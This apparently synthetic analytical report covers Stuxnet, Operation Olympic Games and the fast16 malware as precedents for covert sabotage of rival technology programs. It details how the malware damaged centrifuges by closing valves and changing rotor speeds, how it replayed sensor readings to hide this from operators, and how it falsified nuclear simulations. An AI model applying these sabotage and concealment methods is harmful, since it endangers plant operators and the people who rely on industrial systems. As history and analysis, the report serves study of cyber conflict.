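# Stuxnet and Operation Olympic Games as a precedent for covert sabotage of rival technology programs

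## Natanz, the sabotage campaign and the terms needed to discuss it

Stuxnet is malicious software that attacked the control systems of a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, in central Iran, in the late 2000s. It was meant to break centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, without letting the plant's operators discover the cause. Participants later told The New York Times that the United States and Israel had built it together in a secret campaign code-named Olympic Games. Neither government has formally acknowledged this. The case has become the standard example of a state using computers to sabotage a rival's technology program, and now comes up in debates about whether governments might do the same to foreign artificial intelligence projects.

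### Uranium enrichment and the IR-1 centrifuge

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, atoms of the same element with slightly different weights. More than 99 percent is uranium-238, and about 0.7 percent is the lighter uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. A typical power reactor needs 3 to 5 percent and a nuclear weapon 80 to 95 percent, according to Oelrich and Barzashka's *How a Centrifuge Works*. *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025), a guide from the US government's Office of Nuclear Energy, puts the line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium at 20 percent.

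The two isotopes behave alike chemically, so a plant has to separate them by weight. Engineers first combine the uranium with fluorine to make uranium hexafluoride, which turns to gas at about 56 °C under normal pressure. All natural fluorine atoms weigh the same, so any difference in weight between two molecules of the gas comes from the uranium. The gas then goes into a centrifuge, where a spinning tube called the rotor presses it outward with a force that may be a million times stronger than gravity. Molecules containing uranium-238 crowd slightly more toward the wall, and those containing uranium-235 stay slightly nearer the axis. To increase this very small difference, designers make the gas circulate, one way along the axis and back along the wall, so that the lighter molecules gather at one end and the heavier ones at the other. Pipes draw off an enriched stream from one end and a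 depleted stream from the other.

One centrifuge handles little gas and enriches it only a little. Operators therefore run machines side by side in a group called a stage, which handles more gas, and pass each stage's enriched output to the next. The linked stages form a cascade. According to *To Kill a Centrifuge*, by the German control-system specialist Langner (2013), Iran used cascades of 164 centrifuges in 15 stages until 2012. Fresh gas entered at stage 10, the widest stage, which had 24 machines, and the cascade tapered to two machines at one end and four at the other. These stage sizes come from a list that McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, found inside an early version of the malware.

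The machine that Iran installed by the thousand was the IR-1. Its rotor assembly is reportedly 180 cm long and about 10 cm across, according to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*. Four aluminum tubes make up the rotor, with three flexible steel joints between them. At its nominal speed it turns about 1,064 times a second and its wall moves at 334 meters per second. The aluminum can withstand about 440 to 450. Even so, Iran often ran the machines at 1,007 turns a second to reduce breakage, as officials told Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*

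Iran built the IR-1 from Pakistan's version of a European design from around 1970 that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan had stolen. Albright and Walrond (2011) write in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* that the Dutch original already broke too often and that the parts need extremely exact machining, which Iran may never have mastered. Langner estimates that the IR-1 achieved at best half its theoretical performance, probably because Iran lowered the gas pressure to protect the rotors.

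Iran could build replacement centrifuges more quickly than machines crashed. It also fitted each centrifuge with three fast shut-off valves, which isolated the machine when it began to vibrate so that engineers could replace it while the cascade kept running. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, told Albright and colleagues that failures could reach ten percent a year. At that rate, a plant with 8,692 centrifuges, the number installed at Natanz in November 2009, would lose roughly 870 a year without any sabotage.

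Because IR-1 centrifuges were unreliable, sabotage at Natanz could pass for ordinary failure. In an account The New York Times published on June 1, 2012, one of the architects of the early attacks said the planners had thought the Iranians would blame "bad parts, or bad engineering, or just incompetence". *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D’Ascanio, 2015) abridges that account as a teaching case for law students. The same unreliability makes it hard to measure what Stuxnet did, because a broken IR-1 could have failed without it.

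### Why Natanz alarmed the United States and Israel

An Iranian opposition group in exile made the Natanz site public in August 2002. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and only the piping between them has to change, so an enrichment plant is not in itself evidence of a weapons program. A reactor needs a large amount of slightly enriched uranium, while a bomb needs a small amount of highly enriched uranium. Oelrich and Barzashka estimate that supplying one large power reactor may take ten times the enrichment work needed to make one bomb a year.

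A stockpile of reactor fuel also shortens the time needed to make a weapon, because most of the uranium-238 has already been removed. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, a plant has to remove 800 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 3.5 percent uranium-235 (7 atoms in 200), but only about 192 more to reach 90 percent.

Iran suspended enrichment after talks with Britain, France and Germany in October 2003 and resumed it in 2006. Its president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, took reporters around the plant and spoke of installing more than 50,000 centrifuges. Iran had a single power reactor at the time, and Russia supplied its fuel. Officials in President George W. Bush's administration doubted the civilian explanation, according to the Times account in D’Ascanio, and feared a stockpile that Iran could enrich further if its leaders decided to. This fear did not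 depend on proof that Iran had already decided to build a bomb, and the plant's poor performance did not remove it. Albright and Walrond judged in 2011 that Natanz would probably never make enough fuel for a reactor the size of Iran's own at Bushehr, but that it could still make weapon-grade uranium.

Israeli leaders described an Iranian bomb as a threat to their country's existence and seriously considered bombing the plant, which gave Washington a second reason to worry. Bush had few other tools, because European allies disagreed about what sanctions would cost them and the false claims about Iraq's nuclear program had left him with little credibility on other countries' nuclear programs. American officials hoped that a joint program of sabotage would persuade Israel to hold off on an attack.

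### Malware, controllers and the air gap

Malicious software, or malware, is software written to act on a computer against its owner's wishes. A worm is malware that copies itself from one computer to another. Journalists have called Stuxnet both a worm and a virus. Albright and colleagues preferred the broader word "malware" because Stuxnet appeared to contain several types.

Stuxnet targeted the machinery that computers run, whereas most malware steals data or disables computers. An industrial controller is a small computer that reads sensors and operates valves, motors and other plant equipment according to a stored program. Engineers write that program on an ordinary Windows computer and load it into the controller. According to Langner, a single Siemens controller of one type managed the valves and pressure sensors of up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges, at Natanz. Separate devices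 called frequency converters set the speed of the motors. After taking the code apart, Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2010) concluded in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* that the attackers aimed to rewrite the programs in the controllers and hide the changes from the plant's operators. An attack could go on for months because operators learn what is happening in a cascade hall largely from their screens, and whoever controls the controllers can falsify what the screens show.

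The control systems at Natanz were physically separated from the internet, an arrangement called an air gap. An air gap stops an attacker from reaching a plant over the network, but staff and contractors still have to bring in files, and an infected memory stick or laptop can introduce malware. Malware can also get out the same way. In this report, "escape" means the spread of malware to computers outside its intended target.

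### Timeline

The oldest malware in this story is fast16, which was compiled in 2005. (Compiling turns a programmer's text into a program that a computer can run.) SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) was the first public analysis of it. Symantec's *Fast16* (2026), which The Hacker News (2026) covered in May, later concluded that the malware falsified simulations of nuclear detonations. Neither company has shown that fast16 was part of Olympic Games.

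| Date | Event | What the date rests on |
|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | Iranian exiles make the Natanz site public | Public statement |
| July–August 2005 | Unknown programmers compile the main parts of fast16 | Timestamps in the code |
| November 2005 | Somebody registers an internet address that Stuxnet later uses to report to its operators | Registration record |
| 2006 | President Bush approves Olympic Games | Participants' accounts, with no exact date |
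| November 15, 2007 | Somebody submits Stuxnet 0.5, the oldest version recovered so far, to a public malware-scanning service | Submission record |
| June 22, 2009 | The attackers compile version 1.001 | Timestamp in the code |
| March 1, 2010 | The attackers compile version 1.100 | Timestamp in the code |
| April 14, 2010 | The attackers compile version 1.101 | Timestamp in the code |
| June 17, 2010 | VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, identifies the worm | Company's report |
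| June 1, 2012 | The New York Times describes Olympic Games | Publication |
| October 2016 | James Cartwright, a retired US general, pleads guilty to making false statements in the inquiry into leaks about the operation | Court record |
| April 2026 | SentinelLABS publishes the first analysis of fast16 | Publication |
| May 2026 | Symantec identifies what fast16 was for | Publication |

Some of these dates are more reliable than others. Programmers can set a timestamp to any date, and McDonald and colleagues found that most of the timestamps in Stuxnet 0.5 gave dates around 2001 and looked unreliable. The November 2007 submission shows that Stuxnet existed by then, but whoever released it may have done so earlier.

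The dates for the start of the operation also don't match. The Times dated the impetus for Olympic Games to 2006, but someone registered internet addresses for Stuxnet in November 2005, using a website for a fictitious advertising agency as cover. Perhaps technical preparation began before the president gave his approval, or the participants' memories were off by a few months. The registration record doesn't show who had authorized what, so it can't settle the question.

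### Covert action, attribution and accountability

US law defines a covert action as a government activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, where the government intends that its role will not be apparent or publicly acknowledged. We would therefore expect the government to be silent about Olympic Games whether the operation went well or badly. When the Times published its account in 2012, the US government had only recently acknowledged developing cyberweapons and had never admitted using them.

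Without an official account, outsiders have to rely on the code, the records of infected computers, the IAEA inspectors' counts of centrifuges, what participants told reporters, and court and congressional documents. None of these is enough alone. By 2012 the specialists who had dissected the code had reached no conclusion about who wrote it. Inspectors could count the centrifuges Iran had removed but could not see why it had removed them. Langner, who has no doubt about what the attackers intended, conceded that the trouble visible in the inspectors' reports for 2009 could in theory have had another cause, since no outsider knew how many controllers Stuxnet had infected. The participants knew far more, but most spoke anonymously and could choose what to tell.

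Attribution means identifying who carried out an attack. It can rest on technical traces, intelligence or an admission. The attribution of Stuxnet rests mainly on what officials told journalists, and most specialists now accept it.

Accountability is the duty of decision-makers to explain themselves to a body that can demand their reasons and sanction them if the reasons are bad. That body might be a legislature, a court, the voters or an international tribunal, and it must be able to identify who made the decision. Attribution can succeed without accountability, as when people around the world believe they know who launched an attack but nobody has to answer for it. A president could also account for a secret operation to a few legislators while the public and the victim never learn who was behind it. The usefulness of that would depend on what the legislators hear and whether they can do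 anything about it. Even then, nobody would have to answer to the injured state.

### Three senses of "precedent"

People who call Stuxnet a precedent can mean quite different things, and evidence for one of them is often not evidence for another.

Sometimes "precedent" means proof that something can be done. Symantec, the security company whose researchers did much of the early analysis, judged that Stuxnet proved malicious programs could affect critical national infrastructure. Langner goes further and argues that although the code was tailored to one plant, the tactics would work against many others. This kind of precedent doesn't require anyone to admit responsibility, since engineers can study the code no matter who wrote it. But it does depend on how well the attack worked, which is still disputed.

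"Precedent" can also mean permission that others claim for themselves. In December 2010, well before the Times account appeared, Albright and colleagues warned that countries hostile to the United States might feel justified in attacking American facilities, perhaps with modified Stuxnet code. Because this kind of permission is political and depends on what other governments believe, an official refusal to comment does little to stop them from claiming it. They can also claim it even if the original attack did little damage.

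Lawyers use "precedent" more narrowly, to mean an act that contributes to a legal rule. Customary international law develops from what states generally do in the belief that the law allows or requires it. Secret sabotage fits this process badly, because a government that will not admit to an act offers no legal justification for other states to accept or reject. They can still react to the act itself, and their protests or silence may carry some legal weight. D'Ascanio's teaching case leaves the main questions for students to argue, including whether Stuxnet amounted to an armed attack under the UN Charter and whether its use violated the Charter at all.

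## What the malware code shows about the sabotage

The code is the most direct evidence about the sabotage campaign, because anyone with a copy can check an analyst's claims about it. Researchers have recovered several versions of Stuxnet, which contain two attacks on the rotor, the weakest part of the IR-1 centrifuge. One attack raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges, and the other changed how fast they spun. Most early writing on Stuxnet covered only the speed attack, although Langner considers the pressure attack about ten times as complex.

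Both attacks rely on the same physics. Gas presses against the wall of a spinning rotor, and it presses harder when the machine holds more gas or the rotor turns faster. Too much gas or speed can break the rotor.

### Stuxnet 0.5 and the closed valves

The plant's protection system used fast valves to isolate failing centrifuges. Each isolated machine left fewer to take the same flow of gas, so the pressure in that stage rose. Iran therefore gave each stage an exhaust valve. If a sensor measured too much pressure, the valve opened and released gas into a "dump" line, piping that enrichment plants normally keep for emergencies. Langner suspects that Iran worked out this arrangement between 2003 and 2006.

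Stuxnet 0.5 used the protection system to cause the overpressure that Iran had built it to relieve. According to McDonald and colleagues, the malware first waited for around 30 days, until the plant was running steadily. At least one cascade had to have operated for more than 35 days, or all of them together for more than 297, and most pressure readings had to look normal. The malware then recorded the plant's sensor readings and began playing them back to hide the attack. During the playback, it closed the valves on most of the centrifuges in a cascade while gas kept flowing in. After the pressure had changed enough, or after about two hours, it opened most of the larger valves, held everything in place for a few minutes and went back to waiting.

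*Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), from physicist David Albright's Institute for Science and International Security, counts 110 isolated centrifuges in a cascade of 164. The 54 that stayed open included all 24 in the feed stage, where fresh gas enters. One condition for ending the attack was that pressure near the feed stage reach five times its normal value. The Institute estimates normal pressure at the rotor wall at 20 to 30 torr (atmospheric pressure is 760 torr), so a fivefold increase would bring it to 100 to 150 torr. At room temperature, uranium hexafluoride turns solid at about 130 torr. Solid material on the wall of a fast-spinning rotor can throw it off balance or make it too heavy.

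The number of machines that would break depends on whether gas could leave the cascade. If it couldn't, pressure would rise throughout the cascade, and the Institute thinks all 54 open centrifuges could fail, a third of the total. If the outlets stayed open, the danger would come right after the valves closed. In many stages the malware cut off 70 to 80 percent of the machines, so the remaining 20 to 30 percent would suddenly receive gas meant for all of them, or roughly three to five times their usual flow. By the Institute's preliminary calculation, four to five times the usual flow would probably bring the gas close to solidifying. The feed stage would not get this surge, so up to 30 machines would break per cascade. Langner concludes that the outlets were blocked, because the malware isolated every machine in the first two and last two stages, and a cascade's outlets are at its ends.

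The isolated centrifuges might also have been damaged. Gas trapped inside them kept circulating, and the Institute thinks it could have overheated and partly clogged the small scoops that draw it off. Nobody deliberately runs centrifuges this way, so the effect is poorly understood.

One attack would have destroyed a modest share of the plant's centrifuges. The malware attacked six of a possible 18 cascades. If 30 machines broke in each, the attack would destroy 180 of the 2,952 centrifuges in Natanz's first production unit, or about 6 percent. Even if all 54 machines at risk in each cascade broke, the share would be 11 percent. Natanz could lose ten percent of its centrifuges in an ordinary year, so its operators might well have blamed bad parts.

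Langner goes further and doubts that the attackers wanted any machines to break during the attack. They could have let the pressure rise until the gas solidified everywhere, which would have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges per controller, but Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily in the wreckage. The malware closely monitored the pressure and the condition of the centrifuges and stopped before it caused damage on that scale. Langner infers that the aim was to strain the rotors so that they would fail early, perhaps long after the attack had ended. The Institute puts more weight on immediate breakage, but both analyses describe attackers who limited the damage to stay hidden.

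Stuxnet played a 21-second recording of sensor readings in a loop on the control room's screens. It also fed these false readings to the plant's own control program, so the automatic alarms were not triggered, and it kept the program's commands from reaching the valves. The exhaust valves were harder for the attackers to deal with because separate small devices controlled them. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the malware changed how these devices interpreted their sensors so that they would treat any pressure as normal.

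The code also identifies the target. Engineers name every valve and sensor in a controller's program, and McDonald and colleagues found that the malware checked these names before attacking. The names had to refer to units numbered A21 to A28, and public descriptions of Natanz mention A24, A26 and A28. They also had to fit a plant with 18 cascades per unit, and 15 stages and 164 centrifuges per cascade. One numbering scheme the malware accepted had 43 columns and four rows, which matches the layout of the machines at Natanz. The malware then scored the cascades by their configuration and attacked the six with the highest scores. It is very unlikely that another factory would have passed these checks.

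This precision also made the attack fragile. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, and Langner notes that either change would have made the valve attack useless.

### The rotor-speed attack

The versions compiled from June 2009 onward attacked different controllers, which regulated the speed of the motors. Each controller served one cascade of 164 machines. When Falliere and colleagues took this code apart in 2010, they found that it ran in a slow cycle. The malware raised the speed to 1,410 Hz (turns per second) for 15 minutes and then did nothing for about 27 days. Next it slowed the motors toward 2 Hz for 50 minutes and brought them back to 1,064 Hz, the IR-1's nominal speed. After another wait, the cycle began again.

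The higher speed was close to the limit of the material. The rotor wall moves at 334 meters per second at 1,064 Hz, so at 1,410 Hz it would move at 334 × 1,410 / 1,064, or about 443 meters per second. The aluminum can withstand only 440 to 450. The stress from rotation grows with the square of the speed, so it would rise by about 76 percent. Still, the motors needed several of the 15 minutes to speed up. Langner thinks few rotors would have broken the first time, partly because the attackers planned a different maneuver for the following month, which would have had little point if most of the machines were already wrecked.

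The slowdown exploited another weakness, the critical speeds at which the IR-1's rotor vibrates strongly. The IR-1 normally spins faster than these speeds, so operators have to take it through them whenever they start or stop it, and each passage can break the centrifuge. Slowing the rotor to 2 Hz and speeding it back up takes it through all of them twice. The motors probably slowed smoothly, as in a normal shutdown, so the attackers could not be sure what would break and could only keep repeating the slowdown.

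Langner found that during this attack Stuxnet simply stopped the controller's normal program for up to an hour. It did not play back recorded readings this time, a point he says almost every publication on Stuxnet gets wrong. Any screen that showed rotor speed took the figure from the controller's memory, and nothing updated that memory while the program was stopped, so the old figure stayed on the screen. Since rotor speed hardly changes in normal operation, a frozen number would have looked right.

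The attack on centrifuge speed was much easier to detect than the valve attack. An experienced engineer looking for the fault would eventually have noticed that the control program kept stopping. Staff might also have heard the change in sound as 164 centrifuges slowed from full speed and started up again, although people in the cascade hall wore ear protection. The malware also exchanged unusual messages with the controllers every five seconds, which Langner's laboratory detected easily. A former member of Iran's computer emergency team told Langner that the team had done no tests of its own in 2010.

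The attackers left Iran's protection system switched on, although the malware contained code that could have disabled it. When rotors broke, the valves isolated them as usual. Langner takes this as further evidence that the attackers did not want a catastrophe. He adds that breaking all the running centrifuges at once would not have delayed the program any longer than wearing them out slowly, because in the summer of 2010 Iran had about 4,000 running and another 5,000 in storage. Slow damage also made Iran's engineers doubt their own competence.

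The Institute, by contrast, believes that this version's speed attack destroyed most of the centrifuges in each cascade it hit, which was bound to attract more attention than scattered failures. The code alone can't show which view is right, because it doesn't record how many rotors broke. Inspectors' counts are better evidence of that.

### Why the attackers moved to a cruder method

The attackers started with the more sophisticated routine, which seems odd. In 2010 Langner assumed that the two attacks ran together, and then that the simple one came first. It took several more years to establish that the complex one was older.

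The simplest explanation for the change is that closing valves had not broken enough centrifuges. The Institute considers this a reasonable conclusion, and McDonald and colleagues also infer from the change that Stuxnet 0.5 had not fully met its makers' goals. Stuxnet 0.5 contained an instruction to stop spreading on July 4, 2009, twelve days after the attackers compiled version 1.001. The close dates suggest that the attackers had planned the change and were not reacting to a sudden failure.

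Langner allows that the valve attack may have achieved nothing, but he thinks the larger change was in who ran the operation. Stuxnet 0.5 could enter a computer only through infected engineering files, which somebody had to bring to the plant. The later version could copy itself, and it carried stolen digital certificates and several attacks on previously unknown flaws in Windows. Langner infers that a small group of control-system specialists lost the operation to a much bigger organization with its center "in Maryland", where the US National Security Agency (NSA) has its headquarters. He suspects that the attackers had lost direct access to the people who serviced the plant, or had never had it for the motor controls.

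McDonald and colleagues provide some independent support for this. They found that the early and late versions came mostly from two bodies of code, different enough to suggest separate developers. But the developers of the later versions rewrote parts of the old code for the new system, which looks more like cooperation, or at least an orderly handover, than one group pushing another aside.

Langner suggests that sometime between 2008 and 2009 the people behind Stuxnet realized that they were running the first field test of a new kind of weapon, and that this mattered more to them than Iran's centrifuges. In his view, discovery would end the operation but would also show the world what the United States could do. As support, he cites the evident pride with which officials later described the operation to The New York Times. He does not go so far as to say that the attackers wanted to be caught.

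The code shows that the attackers became less careful. They left the old valve attack, inactive, in the new version, and it gave Langner his best evidence that the target was Natanz. But a simpler motive could also explain the carelessness. Attackers who had lost access to the plant and were disappointed with their first results would have accepted more risk too. Later pride in the operation is weak evidence of what anyone intended in 2009.

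### fast16 and the falsified simulations

Stuxnet hid physical damage behind normal-looking readings. fast16, which dates from 2005, damaged no machinery directly. It changed the results of calculations.

The fast16 malware targeted LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, commercial programs engineers use to simulate car crashes, explosions and the behavior of materials under extreme force. Symantec found that fast16 altered these programs as the computer loaded them, so the files on the disk looked untouched. It recognized them with 101 rules, in nine or ten groups for different editions of the software. It also copied itself to other computers, but only on the same local network, so an engineer who repeated a calculation on another computer on that network would get the same wrong answer. SentinelLABS points out that checking the result on a truly separate computer would have defeated the scheme.

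The simulations model the core of an implosion bomb, in which explosives surround a piece of uranium and squeeze it. Squeezing makes the uranium denser, so a neutron is more likely to hit another nucleus and split it. When the uranium is dense enough, the chain reaction grows, a condition called supercriticality. Engineers run simulations to find out whether a design would squeeze the uranium hard enough to reach this condition.

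The main routines in fast16 ran only when several conditions held, so they would not have affected a simulation of a car crash. The user had to have chosen one of a few mathematical models that describe high explosives, a certain quantity in the simulation had to reach five times its starting value, and the simulated material had to reach a density of 30 grams per cubic centimeter. Uranium normally has a density of about 19, and Symantec says it can reach 30 only under the shock of an implosion device.

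An earlier analysis supports this reading. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, published in the days after the first report on fast16, lists the constants stored in the malware, including 60, 48 and a reference value of 19, all in the same unknown unit. Its author could not tell what the numbers meant, but if the unit is grams per cubic centimeter, 19 is the density of ordinary uranium, and 60 and 48 are among the densities that Symantec later identified in the code.

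Once the density passed 30, fast16 scaled the pressure values down. In LS-DYNA the reduction followed a straight line from 100 percent of the true value at 30 g/cm³ to 1 percent at 60:

share of the true value = 1 − 0.99 × (density − 30) / 30

At 33 g/cm³ this gives 1 − 0.99 × 0.1, or about 90 percent, so the program would use a pressure about ten percent too low. For AUTODYN, Symantec found four other slopes, depending on the edition of the software. The last two columns below are calculated from Symantec's figures in the same way.

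| Program | Share of true value at the end of the slope | Share of true value at 33 g/cm³ | Density at which the error reaches 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LS-DYNA | 1% at 60 g/cm³ | 90% | 31.5 g/cm³ |
| AUTODYN | 42% at 60 g/cm³ | 94% | 32.6 g/cm³ |
| AUTODYN | 10% at 40 g/cm³ | 73% | 30.6 g/cm³ |
| AUTODYN | 10% at 47 g/cm³ | 84% | 30.9 g/cm³ |
| AUTODYN | 8% at 48 g/cm³ | 85% | 31.0 g/cm³ |

In *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, an article in the journalist Kim Zetter's newsletter Zero Day, Albright said engineers would probably have seen nothing unusual if the malware lowered the values by only 1 to 5 percent. With the LS-DYNA slope, errors stay in that range only at densities between about 30.3 and 31.5 g/cm³. At 45 g/cm³, the program would use half the true pressure. So either the simulations barely crossed the threshold, or the errors grew larger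 than Albright's range.

The engineers had no correct result to compare with the false one. The program used each false pressure to calculate the next moment of the simulation, so a ten percent error in one value might not appear as a ten percent error on the final graph. But when a value in the simulation lay between 30 and 65, at least one routine in fast16 made a much larger change, cutting the results to 10 percent of normal and keeping them there.

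### What the engineers were meant to conclude

Analysts agree that fast16 made the simulations wrong, but they disagree about which mistake it was supposed to cause.

Vikram Thakur and Eric Chien of Symantec told Zero Day that the false pressures would make a successful test look like a failure, leading the engineers to conclude that the uranium had not reached supercriticality. They might add explosives or redo their mathematics, but the next simulation would also appear to fail. Albright expects that the program lost time, money and morale as a result. He strongly doubts that the false figures ever caused a real device to explode in an unintended way.

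In Symantec's own test, however, when researchers simulated compression to 33 g/cm³ with fast16 active, the material came out more compressed than it should have been. This makes physical sense if the program understates the pressure inside the uranium, because that pressure resists compression. An engineer who looked at density might then think a bad design worked. Symantec's published analysis leaves the matter open and lists false success, false failure and plain anomalies as possibilities.

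Before anyone knew fast16's target, Reversemode suggested that the malware would make engineers think a material was stronger than it was, so that the finished part would fail early. SentinelLABS listed possible outcomes from slower research to catastrophic damage.

The code also gives some evidence of how the engineers reacted. The attackers seem to have added rules for an older edition of the software after they had already covered a newer one. Symantec suggests that the users had noticed something wrong, blamed the new edition and gone back to the old one, and that the attackers responded by covering that one too. If so, the engineers saw the errors and suspected the software but not sabotage, and the attackers must have had a continuing source of information about which edition was in use. All this depends on the order in which the attackers wrote the rules, which Symantec infers but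 cannot prove.

Whether the malware was meant to produce false failures or false successes matters for judging the operation. False failures would mostly waste the engineers' time, while false successes could lead someone to build and test a device that behaves differently from the design, with people standing near the explosives. The code doesn't show which risk its developers had accepted.

### Who made fast16, and Antiy's objection

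The strongest clue to the origin of fast16 is an entry in one of the NSA hacking tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers stole and published in 2017. The tool lists file names that might reveal another intruder on a computer NSA operators had entered, with advice on whether to withdraw or treat that intruder as friendly. The entry for "fast16" reads "Nothing to see here – carry on". SentinelLABS connected this entry to the malware through a file path left in the code.

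The list shows that the NSA knew about fast16 and did not want its operators to interfere with it. That is equally consistent with an American program and an Israeli or other allied one. The remaining evidence is less specific. Markers in the code follow a record-keeping style used on Unix systems in the 1970s and 1980s, which SentinelLABS associates with government and military work. Whoever wrote fast16 also had to understand both nuclear weapons physics and the internals of the simulation software. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls fast16 "almost certainly state-sponsored, probably US in origin". Zero Day names the United States, Israel or another ally as the likely source.

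The evidence that Iran was the target is good but incomplete. Albright cites the timing, the access the attackers needed and the focus on uranium. He also says academic publications show that both simulation programs were in Iran at the time, but he can't exclude North Korea or possibly Syria as the target. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024) found many Iranian studies that probably violate the 2015 nuclear agreement's ban on modeling nuclear explosives, but these studies are recent and provide little evidence about 2005.

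Another difficulty is that US intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, two years before fast16 was compiled. Israeli and German agencies believed that the work resumed in 2005. Albright thinks it continued on a much smaller scale, mainly as computer simulation, which would make simulation software an obvious target.

In *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, the Chinese security company Antiy praises SentinelLABS's technical work and treats fast16 as an American military operation, but objects to how SentinelLABS publicized the discovery. SentinelLABS belongs to the American company SentinelOne, which sells to the US government and employs people with ties to it. The company presented its findings in April 2026, when negotiations with Iran were close to collapse and another war seemed possible. Antiy believes the purpose was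 to frighten Iran and other adversaries by displaying American ability. It also complains that SentinelLABS mentioned Iran's possible violations of the nuclear agreement but never asked whether the sabotage itself was lawful.

Antiy is right on one factual point, the timing of fast16 relative to Stuxnet. SentinelLABS wrote that fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet, but that is true only if Stuxnet is dated from its discovery in 2010. Stuxnet's first internet addresses were registered about two months after fast16 was compiled, and Zero Day also describes the two as contemporary.

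Antiy has much less evidence for its charge of psychological warfare. It cites the timing of the publication and SentinelOne's government contracts and dramatic language, but gives no evidence that any official asked for the publication. There is also another explanation for the timing. According to Zero Day, a SentinelOne researcher found the file in 2019, failed for years to understand it and then made progress with the help of AI. The disclosure can still intimidate Iran even if nobody intended it to.

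Antiy also wrote before Symantec had identified what fast16 did. It relied on SentinelLABS's early list of candidate programs, which included Chinese software for designing buildings and a Portuguese program for modeling water, and concluded that fast16 might cause bridges and dams to fail years later through errors in the fifth or sixth digit. Symantec's figures don't support this conclusion, because they describe a ten percent error in the pressure of compressed uranium.

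### From the code to its authors and effects

Analysts can establish a good deal about an attack's purpose from code like this, and something about the attackers. The valve names in Stuxnet 0.5 point to Natanz, and the density threshold in fast16 points to nuclear weapons research. Langner argues that Stuxnet was too complex to work without thorough tests, and that these required a full working cascade of IR-1 centrifuges with real uranium hexafluoride, because empty machines respond differently. No criminal group could have built such a cascade, so the attackers must have had a government's resources.

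Even if the code points to a government, the files don't show who approved the operation, what that person knew about the risks, or whether any lawyer or legislator had a say. The code would look much the same whether the different developers worked for one agency, two agencies, or two countries.

The effects of the sabotage are just as hard to establish. The Institute found signs in inspectors' data that the valve attack may have had some effect, but called its conclusion preliminary. There is even less evidence about the effects of fast16, because no affected engineer has publicly described the experience and nobody has shown that the victims ever found the malware.

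Stuxnet's makers designed it to act by itself because of the air gap at Natanz. According to McDonald and colleagues, the attackers could send updates to Stuxnet 0.5 but could not direct it in detail. Langner found no function in Stuxnet that could disable the malicious code in a controller once installed. The attackers could stop sending new attack routines, but to remove the existing ones, somebody at Natanz would have had to reload the controllers from a clean computer, so a president who ordered a halt could not have stopped the attacks already installed.

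## How the worm spread beyond Natanz and was found

### Crashing computers in Iran

In June 2010 a customer in Iran asked VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, why its computers kept crashing and restarting. Sergey Ulasen, who led the team behind the company's antivirus program, first suspected a badly configured copy of Windows or a conflict between programs, he told Eugene Kaspersky in *The Man Who Found Stuxnet* (2011). Then he learned that other computers on the customer's network were crashing too, including some with a fresh installation of Windows, and concluded that malware was the cause. His team connected to one of the computers remotely and found it.

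Stuxnet could infect fully updated Windows computers because it exploited flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed. Its drivers, the parts that run deep inside Windows, were also signed with a genuine digital certificate, which identifies a program's maker. The certificate belonged to Realtek, a Taiwanese chip company, and Ulasen's team concluded that someone must have stolen it.

VirusBlokAda tried to warn Microsoft and Realtek privately but got no proper answer from either. Ulasen then published his findings on VirusBlokAda's website and on a security forum. The journalist Brian Krebs reported the story, and Frank Boldewin, a security researcher, noticed the worm's connection to Siemens control software. Ulasen finally reached Microsoft's security team through a contact at an antivirus testing company.

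The response sped up in July, according to Symantec's timeline. On July 16 Microsoft issued a public warning, and Verisign, a company that manages certificates, revoked Realtek's certificate. The next day the security company Eset found a Stuxnet driver with a certificate from a second firm, JMicron. Verisign revoked that one too. On August 2 Microsoft fixed the flaw that had let the worm run automatically from memory sticks.

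### From suspected espionage to Natanz

Researchers first thought Stuxnet was a spying tool. In *Fully Operational*, her testimony to a House subcommittee, Zetter (2025) recalls that they suspected China of stealing factory designs, because the worm searched every infected computer for Siemens software. On August 6, 2010, Symantec reported that Stuxnet could insert code into industrial controllers and hide it there, which a spy would have had little reason to do.

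The researchers still had to work out which plant the attackers wanted to sabotage. Langner suggested Iran's nuclear power reactor at Bushehr, but called his theory highly speculative. The security specialist Bruce Schneier saw nothing in the evidence that pointed to the reactor. Symantec's dossier gave a gas pipeline and a power plant as examples of possible targets.

By December 2010, attention had moved to Natanz. Albright and colleagues, in a paper excerpted by D'Ascanio (2015), pointed out that the malware returned the motors to the IR-1's nominal speed. They thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation for damage at the plant, but still had questions. The case became much stronger in 2013, when McDonald and colleagues published the valve names from Stuxnet 0.5. In November 2014, *Stuxnet* (2014), an analysis by the Russian security company Kaspersky, still treated Fordow, another Iranian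 enrichment site, as a possible target, but it left out Stuxnet 0.5, which contained the best evidence for Natanz.

### The infection logs

Each time Stuxnet infected a computer, it recorded the time and the computer's name, network domain and internet address in a log inside its own file. The next copy carried the whole log and added another entry, so anyone who recovered a copy could trace its path back to the first computer.

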